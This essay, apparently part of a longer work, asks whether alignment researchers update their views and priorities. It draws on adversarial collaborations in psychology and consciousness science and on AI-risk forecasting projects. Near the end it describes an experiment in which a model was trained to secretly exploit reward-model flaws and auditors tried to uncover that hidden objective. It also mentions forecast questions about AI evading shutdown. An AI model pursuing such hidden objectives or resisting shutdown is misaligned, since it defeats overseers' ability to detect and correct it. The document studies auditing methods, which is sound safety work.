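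An older experiment suggests that specialists' treatment preferences are hard to change. Moore, O'Sullivan and Tannock (1990), in *Are treatment strategies of urologic oncologists influenced by the opinions of their colleagues?*, asked 227 cancer specialists in Britain, Canada and the United States how they would want to be treated if they had the disease themselves. They then sent the specialists a summary of everyone's answers, divided by specialty and country, and asked again. For localised prostate cancer, radiation oncologists' support for radiation rose from 92% to 100%. Support for surgery fell from 79% to 68% among American urologists but rose from 61% to 71% among Canadian ones.

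Moore and colleagues concluded that most of the 157 respondents had kept their preferences. Over 95% of them knew that the treatment of localised prostate cancer was controversial, so ignorance of their colleagues' views can't explain why they did. AE Studio's survey suggested the same about alignment researchers.

The clearest change was in treatment choices for advanced bladder cancer, in the direction the law of the hammer would predict. The share of specialists who chose treatment that included chemotherapy rose from 28% to 43% overall, and from 50% to 79% among medical oncologists, who administer it. Moore and colleagues knew of no definitive new evidence that would justify the increase.

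More encouragingly, 58% of the specialists would have offered a patient a trial that randomly assigned surgery or radiation for prostate cancer, although only 29% would have entered it themselves. Moore and colleagues had no earlier figure for offering the trial to patients, so the summary of colleagues' opinions may not explain the result. Still, many doctors were evidently willing to support a fair test of the treatments even though they firmly preferred one. An interpretability researcher might likewise remain convinced that white-box methods are best and still help to compare them with behavioural tests.

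### A mixed panel for alignment projects

The comparison with medicine has important limits. A urologist and a radiation oncologist agree on the diagnosis and choose from a short list of treatments, whereas alignment researchers often disagree about what the problem is. The law of the hammer can therefore bias how they define the problem, before a panel has any options to compare.

Patients' outcomes also become known eventually. In 1998, a panel of typical urologists and radiation oncologists would probably have agreed to treat many men who could safely have waited. Trials could later show that surgery did not improve ten-year survival, and doctors could revise their advice. Alignment researchers can check smaller claims, such as whether a probe finds a deception that someone has planted in a model. But they have no such feedback on whether a method will keep far more capable systems safe,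 so a panel of them could agree on the wrong project and never find out.

Even so, a laboratory could borrow the basic arrangement by letting a mixed panel decide on a project. Suppose an interpretability team wants to spend a year building probes for models that deliberately underperform on tests. The team would write down its plan, and a panel of researchers from interpretability, evaluations, control and agent foundations would approve, change or reject it. The panel should also include someone with no stake in any of the methods. According to health-1newsworld, Sah and colleagues similarly proposed that an oncologist who specialises in neither surgery nor radiation help prostate cancer patients decide. Panel members could submit written opinions before the discussion, so that hesitant members are harder to overlook. Funders' grant panels already do something like this, although their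 reviewers have their own specialties.

The panel would need authority, because a team free to ignore its advice could return to the original plan after the meeting. Its effect would be fairly easy to study. A laboratory with 40 proposals a year could randomly send 20 of them to the panel and let the other teams decide as usual. Six months later, it could compare how far the projects in each group had departed from their written plans. This would measure a change in allocation without requiring anyone to change career. Panel members could also rank the subfields privately before joining and again a year later, to show whether their own priorities had changed.

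## Do adversarial collaborations change scientists' minds?

The cancer specialists who read a summary of their colleagues' opinions mostly kept their own, but many would have helped to test two treatments against each other. Adversarial collaborations, in which opponents run a joint study instead of attacking each other's papers, make use of that willingness. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the practice, and Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published a protocol for it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). They called the method new, but apologised in an *Erratum* (2001) a few months later because Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had run a similar study of goal-setting with Edwin Locke in 1988.

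### How the procedure works

Clark (2022), a psychologist who has taken part in several of these projects, gives advice that adds to the 2001 protocol. Together, they suggest the following steps:

1. The two sides write down what they disagree about and revise the statement until both accept it.
2. They choose an arbiter whom both trust to settle arguments about the design and, if necessary, collect the data.
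3. They agree on a first study. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least to some extent, and how it would interpret a result it does not expect. The arbiter records the answers.
4. They preregister the plan, which means filing the methods and analyses before they collect any data.
5. They run the study, having accepted in advance that it will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment.
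6. They publish a joint paper, with separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other.

Clark added preregistration to adversarial collaboration, where Mellers and colleagues had relied on the arbiter's records. A preregistered study still needs an opponent. *Keep Your Enemies Close* (Clark, Costello and colleagues, 2022) points out that a scientist can preregister a study and still choose a definition that protects a favourite theory. For example, an evaluations researcher might define deception as something visible in a model's answers, which would make tools for reading the model's internals look unnecessary before the study begins. An interpretability researcher would object to that definition at the first step.

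### One dispute from start to finish

The 2001 protocol came out of a dispute about a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and concerned about social justice. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is a mistake, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people make it because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical one.

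Critics replied that the mistake disappears when people estimate frequencies, such as how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky found that it persisted when different people estimated each group, so that nobody could compare the two questions. Ralph Hertwig then objected that "bank tellers and feminists" might mean both groups added together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", in which case a larger number would be correct.

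This gave the two sides something they could test. Hertwig proposed the clumsier phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as a sum, and predicted that the mistake would vanish. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted that the mistake would remain. Both expected it to vanish with a third phrase, "bank tellers who are feminists". Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each student estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to one of the groups, with these average results:

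| Group | Experiment 1: one unrelated group to estimate as well | Experiment 2: no unrelated groups | Experiment 3: five unrelated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favoured Kahneman on the disputed phrase. Its other results were awkward for both sides, because the mistake appeared even with "who are" (34.6), while a parallel story about a man, James, produced no mistake with any wording. Hertwig suspected that the unrelated group, high school teachers in Linda's case, was affecting the answers. He used his extra experiment to remove it, and the mistake disappeared with "and are", which completely surprised Kahneman. Kahneman used his to add five unrelated groups and have students start by ranking them all, and the mistake came back.

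Each man had an explanation that suited his theory. Hertwig noted that the five extra groups had lowered the estimate for bank tellers while hardly changing the one for "and are", so the choice of extra groups could make the mistake appear or disappear. Kahneman thought that comparing groups led people to rely on resemblance, while a single question encouraged them to read carefully. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes overcome the tendency to rely on resemblance. Mellers and colleagues wrote that they had disagreed at the start and still did.

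They had nevertheless learned that the unrelated questions mattered, which none of them had anticipated. Their published design also let other psychologists repeat the test with 1,032 people. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* reports this replication, in which the results for Linda supported Kahneman and Tversky's account.

### What other participants say

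Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked whether other participants had similar experiences. They found 18 projects and approached all 87 people involved. Twenty-nine from 13 projects replied, 24 by survey and the rest in interviews. Three of the 29 had been arbiters.

Of 29 respondents asked whether either side had shifted its beliefs, ten (34%) reported a change, seven (24%) reported none, and twelve (41%) gave a more complicated answer. Some of the complicated answers described learning when each theory applied, and one person rejected the question, arguing that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science. Some who reported no change said the results had been inconclusive, which can be a good reason not to change one's mind.

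Nobody said the results had favoured the opponent, which is more worrying. Respondents often thought the evidence supported their own side, and five complained that their adversary had not moved far enough. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought no result so far had warranted it, because both sides had usually been exaggerating. If so, it was reasonable for participants not to abandon their views entirely, but many still took mixed results as support for their own side.

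They were much more positive about the experience. Most said the collaboration had been harder than their usual projects, mainly because agreeing on methods took so long, but most also thought it had produced better work, and none thought it had produced worse. When asked about personal conflict, they most commonly answered that there had been none. Twenty-seven would do it again, although nine of them were hesitant and would want the right opponent or question. Many had also become more sceptical of behavioural science after seeing how easily a study's design can favour one side. For researchers prone to the law of the hammer, this change of mind about methods might be more useful than a concession about a particular theory.

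All of these figures come from people who finished, or nearly finished, a joint paper. Isch and colleagues knew of one project whose members had given up and published separately, but nobody from a failed project replied. Other failures probably left no public trace. People whose collaboration collapsed in anger would presumably be less keen to repeat it, so the 27 out of 29 is likely to make the method look better than it is.

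The effect on the belief figures is harder to guess. The true share of people who changed their minds could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 58 who did not reply had done so, to 78%, if all of them had. Those whose theories did badly may have been less willing to answer, which would help explain why nobody reported losing. Scientists who suspect that their theory is weak may also refuse to collaborate.

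Even the respondents' answers are rough evidence of belief change, because respondents were recalling it afterwards, sometimes many years later. Isch and colleagues recommend asking participants about their beliefs before and after a project, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done in its studies of disagreement about AI risk.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious project of this kind tested two theories of consciousness against each other. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its proponents locate that network mainly at the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of information when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a central role in this process, which is called ignition.

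Leading proponents of both theories, including Stanislas Dehaene for global neuronal workspace theory and Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi for integrated information theory, agreed on the predictions in advance. They co-authored the published plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). A consortium of researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

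The experimenters showed 256 participants images of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull. The theories' predictions differed on where the brain holds information about an image, how long the relevant activity lasts, and which regions synchronise.

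| | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Location of information | Back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front. This held. | Prefrontal cortex as well. This held for the type of image, but mostly failed for the direction it faced. |
| Duration of activity | As long as the image is visible. This held for the type of image, but failed for the direction it faced. | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears. The second burst was missing. |
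| Synchronised regions | Areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible. This failed. | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly. This failed on the planned measure, but an exploratory measure found it. |

The missing second burst was the most serious problem for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. Insensitive equipment is unlikely to explain this, because many of those electrodes responded when an image appeared, and electrodes in visual areas detected its disappearance. The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex. Limited measurement is a somewhat more plausible explanation here, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for this prediction.

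Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They listed the challenges to each theory, and each theory's proponents then gave their own interpretation. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, workspace proponents have also published a separate interpretation of the data.

The design left them considerable room to do so. Ferrante and colleagues warned that a theorist could revise a claim about brain regions and keep the theory's mathematical or computational core. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* likewise calls all three predictions "quite peripheral" because they concern neural activity. A scientist may be right to keep a theory after a peripheral prediction fails, but an observer can't easily distinguish this from stubbornness unless the two sides agreed beforehand how much each failure should count.

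Alignment researchers would face the same difficulty. If a probe misses a deception planted in a model, an interpretability researcher can blame that probe, probes in general, or the idea of reading a model's internals. The participants should decide before the test which of these a failure would count against. Otherwise the interpretability researcher will probably blame the probe, while an evaluations researcher will blame the whole approach.

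### Psychologists who did revise their beliefs

McDiarmid's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, offers more hopeful evidence. He asked psychologists to read summaries of published experiments and estimate the probability that each effect was real, meaning larger than trivial. Twelve to eighteen months later, he showed them the results when many laboratories repeated the experiments, and asked again. His analysis covered 1,096 people.

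He compared their answers with those of an ideal reasoner who trusts the replications. Such a reasoner averages the earlier estimate and the new result, giving more weight to the more precise one. Because the replications were large, the new result usually counted for far more.

| Average confidence that the effect is real | Before | After | Ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where confidence should have fallen | 63% | 28% | 5% |
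| Where confidence should have risen | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists therefore moved about 60% of the way to the ideal answer when the evidence went against an effect, and about 40% of the way when it supported one. Some of the shortfall could reflect reasonable doubts about the replications. But those who gave a replication the best possible ratings still ended at 17% on average, when they should have fallen to 4%.

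This is a much larger change than most adversarial collaborators describe, and several differences between the studies might explain it. McDiarmid's participants judged evidence from other laboratories, mostly about experiments they had not run themselves. Each question concerned a single effect, which a psychologist could give up without abandoning a theory. They answered in a survey, with no opponent who could claim victory if they changed their minds. The replications also tended to produce clearer results than the adversarial collaborations did, so participants had more reason to change their minds.

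The evidence that reputation is the main difference is weaker than one might expect. McDiarmid asked participants how much they wanted each finding to be supported. Those who wanted it more lowered their confidence more after unfavorable results, partly because they had started out more confident. Among people with the same initial confidence, each additional point on the five-point scale was associated with a final estimate only about two percentage points higher. Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Can scientists change their minds?*, conclude that personal investment did not undermine updating. But hoping that a finding will hold up is a mild investment compared with having built a laboratory and a career on it, and the study can't show how scientists with that much invested would update.

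Psychologists who scored higher on intellectual humility revised their beliefs slightly more than others did. Those who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias and motivated reasoning revised theirs no more than others, so alignment researchers probably would not correct for the law of the hammer merely by learning about it.

Adversarial collaborators could use McDiarmid's comparison with an ideal reasoner. Suppose one theory gives a result an 80% chance and its rival gives it 20%. If the result occurs, an onlooker who began with 50% on each theory should now put 80% on the first. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a newer consciousness project that registers the theorists' predictions and will compare the theories by a similar Bayesian method. The participants may still refuse to change their minds, but everyone else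 will be able to see how far they are from the ideal reasoner's conclusion.

### Kahneman's verdict

Kahneman, a leading promoter of adversarial collaboration, came to expect it to change few minds. In a late lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, he said, "People don't change their minds." He traced this view to a friendly dispute about attention some forty years earlier with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a plausible way to reconcile it with her theory within minutes. When she finally designed a test of his theory and the result contradicted it, he found a way to reconcile it too.

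He called this sudden ingenuity a benefit of 15 IQ points. It is much easier to think of a small amendment that reconciles a theory with an awkward result after the experiment, because the scientist can work backward from the result instead of reasoning forward from the theory. So the arbiter's records can prove what a scientist promised to conclude, but the scientist may sincerely believe that the promise overlooked something.

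Kahneman predicted that the consciousness theorists would, in good faith, go back on their commitment to take unwelcome results seriously. The published responses don't settle whether he was right, because the agreed format let each side publish its own interpretation of the results.

When studies of behavioural priming failed to replicate, Kahneman publicly retracted a chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that had relied on them, yet he could not name one important opinion that he had changed as a result. McDiarmid measured beliefs about whether particular findings are true, which Kahneman did change, but the law of the hammer concerns the broader opinions that he kept. He also admitted that he accepted challenges to his theories only from experiments done in his preferred way, and that he had formed his basic tastes in psychology before graduate school. If alignment researchers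 are similar, losing a test might persuade one to drop a particular probe without weakening her preference for interpretability.

Kahneman still thought the method worthwhile, in part because it leads to better tests. Scientists tend to unknowingly choose experiments that favour their own theories, whereas an opponent looks for experiments that might count against those theories. Kahneman would have had little reason to remove the unrelated questions from the Linda study, for instance, but Hertwig suggested it, and the change produced the study's most surprising result. The arbiters whom Isch and colleagues consulted could also see that each team, working alone, would have made different choices and reached confident, contradictory conclusions.

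Adversarial collaborations also benefit people who have not yet taken a side. Kahneman observed that priming researchers never conceded, but that everyone now knows a graduate student would be unwise to stake a job search on a priming study. This is only an anecdote, and the failed replications that ended enthusiasm for priming were mostly not adversarial collaborations. McDiarmid's experiment is better support, because his participants were largely onlookers and their beliefs moved more than halfway when they learned that an effect was doubtful. In alignment, the equivalent onlookers would be students choosing a subfield and funders deciding what to support, and their choices could change the balance of the field even if no established researcher changed their mind.

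But onlookers can benefit only if the collaborations take place. Kahneman once proposed that journal editors require critics and their targets to attempt something like this. According to a post quoted in Lee's *Adversarial Collaborations*, such procedures were still rare 21 years later.

### Do participants work on different things afterwards?

No known study has followed adversarial collaborators to see whether they later chose different topics. None of the ten questions in Isch and colleagues' survey was about this, and McDiarmid measured only beliefs. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how Koch and Tononi have continued to test the same two theories, now in monkeys and mice, with Lionel Naccache, a proponent of workspace theory. But the animal work was already under way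 when the human results appeared, so it is weak evidence of how they responded to those results.

A first study would take little work, because Isch and colleagues list 17 of the projects by name and the participants' publications are public. Researchers could classify each participant's papers from the five years before and after a collaboration, then make the same comparison for scientists who had argued about the same question without collaborating. Self-selection could explain a difference between the groups, but if there were no difference, it would be hard to recommend adversarial collaboration as a way of changing what participants work on.

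## What have adversarial collaborations about AI achieved?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration about AI risk and recorded participants' beliefs before and after it, so nobody had to remember what they used to think. A year earlier, the institute had held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, discussed threats to humanity. The specialists were more worried about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views during the four-month tournament, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

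Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had spent too little time on each other's arguments, and that few of the experts could make the case for AI risk well. The 2023 project was partly a test of those explanations.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The institute started its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

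The sceptics started with a reading list on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls, and the debate continued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start and the end, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

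| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said this was because of policy responses to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to react. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arose, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to a less final AI takeover, and one gave no reason. So by their own account, at most three of the six changes came from the discussion.

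Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains why the groups still disagreed, because each could summarise the other's main arguments in a final survey. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online announcement noticed an important omission. The sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics' list began with the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Each group had assumed a different default outcome and asked the other to show why it would not happen, and people can miss that kind of difference even when they summarise an opponent's arguments accurately.

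The project did help to locate the disagreement, much of which was about when AI would become dangerous rather than whether it would. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups' median estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years were 30% and 40% respectively. Both the median sceptic and the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, but in 2450 and 2045 respectively.

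### How to score a crux

The institute and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four questions. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. From these answers, the institute worked out how likely the participants should think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

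Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, in which case her estimate would rise to 28%. For her beliefs to be consistent, her two possible future estimates must average out at her present one:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

She should therefore fall to 15.7% if AI does not show these abilities. The crux's value of information is the amount by which she expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty. The published scores match this formula, in which U is the catastrophe and C is the crux:

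VOI = H(U) − [P(C) × H(U given C) + P(not C) × H(U given not C)]

H is entropy, which is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. For a probability p, using logarithms to base 10:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Alice's uncertainty is 0.2173 now. It would be 0.2575 after a yes and 0.1887 after a no, so the calculation is:

0.2173 − (0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887) = 0.0045

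If an oracle told her whether the catastrophe would happen, she would gain the full 0.2173. The crux is worth about 2% of that, which was typical of the concerned group's best questions. In *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code for the project, a participant called Eve saw a 15% chance of a deadly cyberattack, but her estimate of catastrophe would stay at 3% whether it happened or not, so that crux scored zero for her.

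Scores like these could reveal a weak research plan. If an interpretability researcher says an experiment matters but would rank interpretability just as highly after either result, the experiment has no value of information for that ranking, even if it teaches her a lot about neural networks.

### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

A crux may inform both sides without bringing them together, so the institute also calculated how each answer would change the disagreement between every sceptic and every concerned participant. The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Blake and Yael (the institute's aliases) were the median pair on this question:

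| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The institute combined their forecasts into a 22.2% chance of a yes, using the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then:

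0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is about one point less than today, or 4.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35% because they scored the disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart, since it would alarm Yael much more than Blake. They would come closer only if the testers found nothing, and only because Yael would worry a little less. Other sceptics would react to a yes more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, which is still far from the concerned group. That sceptic also thought a yes had only a 1% chance.

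Consistency also limits how much sceptics can expect their estimates to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot also think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. A catastrophe could also still happen in the seventy years after 2030.

A much better crux is possible in principle. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but that both would move to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and to below 1% if it did not. They disagree about the risk because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove nearly all of their disagreement. A crux works this well when two people expect different answers but agree on what each answer would imply. The project found no crux nearly as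 good as this example.

The two groups found different questions informative. For the concerned participants, the most informative was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Neel Nanda, would say that their estimates of the risk had halved. If so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, followed by whether superforecasters would expect a technology capable of causing extinction to exist by 2100.

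So each group would learn the most if people like themselves changed their minds. This can be sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably seen good evidence. But if alignment subfields behave the same way, an interpretability researcher might ignore an evaluations researcher's criticism until another interpretability researcher repeats it.

Six questions were worthless to the median member of both groups, including whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment. Poor wording may explain some of these results. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems would seek power or self-preservation as a step towards other goals, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of such behaviour scored zero, partly because participants thought the demonstrations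 would be easy to produce.

The institute asked about each crux separately, so it did not learn how participants would respond if several came true together. A related project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tested a way for experts to arrange informative questions about AI risk into a simplified network of probabilities.

### When the answers arrive

Most of the cruxes have a deadline in 2030. METR could conclude at any time that models have the abilities in question, but it can conclude that they don't only when the deadline passes. Blake's and Yael's views would move closer if the answer is no, so the expected convergence cannot happen before the end of 2030. They may also disagree about whether the conditions have been met. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found parts of the wording confusing, and thought one criterion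 would be much harder than the others for models that need specialised hardware.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament on AI and other risks were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. This tie gives funders little help in deciding which group to believe about 2100. Both groups expected one prominent AI milestone too late. Superforecasters predicted that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts predicted 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

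### Beliefs about risk and choices about research

The 2023 project is good evidence that intelligent people can argue about AI risk for weeks, understand much of what the other side says, and barely change their minds. It is weaker evidence about the law of the hammer, because the disagreement was about the size of a risk and was mostly between forecasters and experts. Interpretability and evaluations researchers may agree that the risk is 20% but disagree about how to reduce it. The institute did not ask participants which research direction they favoured or measure how they spent their time afterwards.

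Even a large difference in risk estimates may have little effect on priorities. Some sceptics considered a 1% risk high, and one thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

A shorter and much less demanding event moved people further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the five researchers named in the crux about changing minds, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments and questions to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

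Their average estimate that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended heavily on how much people already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
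| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Familiarity was not significantly correlated with people's estimates before the event, so the difference between the groups appeared during it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, for instance that a model trained on human writing might be easier to align. But two people account for the fall among experts. The more reliable finding is that people who knew the subject well changed their estimates less, which could be expected either because they had already weighed the arguments or because they had stopped listening to them.

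The event also had no comparison group, and people answered immediately after a persuasive talk by someone who co-wrote the study. Nobody can tell how much of the change came from the exchange with Kestin, or whether the change lasted a week.

The survey did ask whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the event, 93% agreed, and afterwards 96% did. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. However, agreeing did not commit respondents to anything, and the question did not make them choose between kinds of research. Alignment researchers mostly resemble the people in the bottom two rows of the table, so a similar event for them would probably change little. Students who have not chosen a subfield are closer to the top row, so the choice of speaker could matter a lot for them.

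### Debates between alignment researchers

Alignment researchers often argue in public, but few of these arguments are structured as adversarial collaborations. The best-known attempt is a series of conversations that MIRI published from late 2021. In some of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and a leading figure in agent foundations, argued with Paul Christiano, who had done much of the early work on scalable oversight. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden jumps, which affects how much researchers can learn from today's systems before more dangerous ones arrive.

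They had trouble finding a near-term event on which their theories clearly differed, and eventually chose the mathematical olympiad. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. When AI reached that standard, Yudkowsky's forecast looked better, but only modestly. An onlooker who had begun with even odds on the two forecasts should have moved to about two thirds on his:

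16 ÷ (16 + 8) ≈ 67%

That is a weak result for so much discussion of how AI will develop, and it has little bearing on whether agent foundations or scalable oversight deserves more researchers. No known follow-up measured whether the conversations changed what either man, or any reader, worked on.

In *anti debate daniel kokotajlo and dean ball on ai policy*, Boeree introduces a more cooperative format. After a conventional debate about government regulation of AI, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball had to present each other's views in their strongest form and criticise their own. They then looked for common ground or new solutions. Interpretability and evaluations researchers could easily borrow the format, although people who argue against themselves on camera are still performing for an audience.

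### Using an auditing game to compare methods

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. They gave the model to four teams that did not know the objective. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

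This is limited evidence for white-box methods. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained clues to the objective, and the effect of the tools can't be separated from the skill of the people using them. The comparison involved only four teams and one model. The teams also weren't trying to settle a dispute, so nobody had promised to do anything differently after the result.

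A laboratory could turn the game into a full adversarial collaboration. Suppose its interpretability and evaluations teams disagree about whether white-box tools catch anything important that behavioural tests miss. As arbiters, AI control researchers train 20 models and plant a different hidden objective in each. The two teams examine every model for the same number of hours, one with white-box tools and the other with behavioural tests. Neither sees the training data. Each team submits one written description of each model's objective, so it cannot win by guessing repeatedly.

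What matters is the number of objectives that the interpretability team finds and the evaluations team misses. In this invented example, the interpretability team expects six and the evaluations team expects one. Before the audit, both teams and the head of the laboratory, who controls the budget, sign an agreement:

| Objectives found only with white-box tools | What happens to next year's computing budget |
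|---|---|
| 4 or more | A fifth of the evaluations team's share moves to interpretability |
| 2 or 3 | No change |
| 0 or 1 | A fifth of the interpretability team's share moves to evaluations |

If the interpretability team is right that each model has a 30% chance of adding to the count, the count will be four or more about 89% of the time. If the evaluations team is right that the chance is 5%, the count will be zero or one about 74% of the time. In both cases, the budget has less than a 2% chance of moving in the wrong direction. A count of four or more would be about 56 times as likely under the interpretability team's forecast as under the evaluations team's. An onlooker who began with even odds should then put 98% on the interpretability team's forecast, a far bigger change than the olympiad justified.

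These calculations assume that the 20 models are independent, which they would not be if the arbiters planted every objective in the same way. The losing team could also object that planted objectives are easier or harder to find than ones that develop naturally. Both teams should therefore approve the planting method in advance and write down how much a loss would count against their approach. The result would still apply just to present models, which is why the agreement moves only a fifth of a budget.

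The laboratory could privately ask members of both teams, before the audit and a year later, which subfield a talented newcomer should join. Compute logs would show whether the laboratory had kept its promise. But the agreement fixes only the first year's budget, and the teams would negotiate the second year's freely. If the losing team then asked for its old share back without offering new evidence, the audit would have changed the laboratory's spending for a year but not the team's priorities.

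## Can researchers red-team their own agenda?

An auditing contest needs a willing rival team. A team without one can still red-team its own agenda, but the people looking for flaws then have the most to lose from finding them, and people are poor judges of their own bias.

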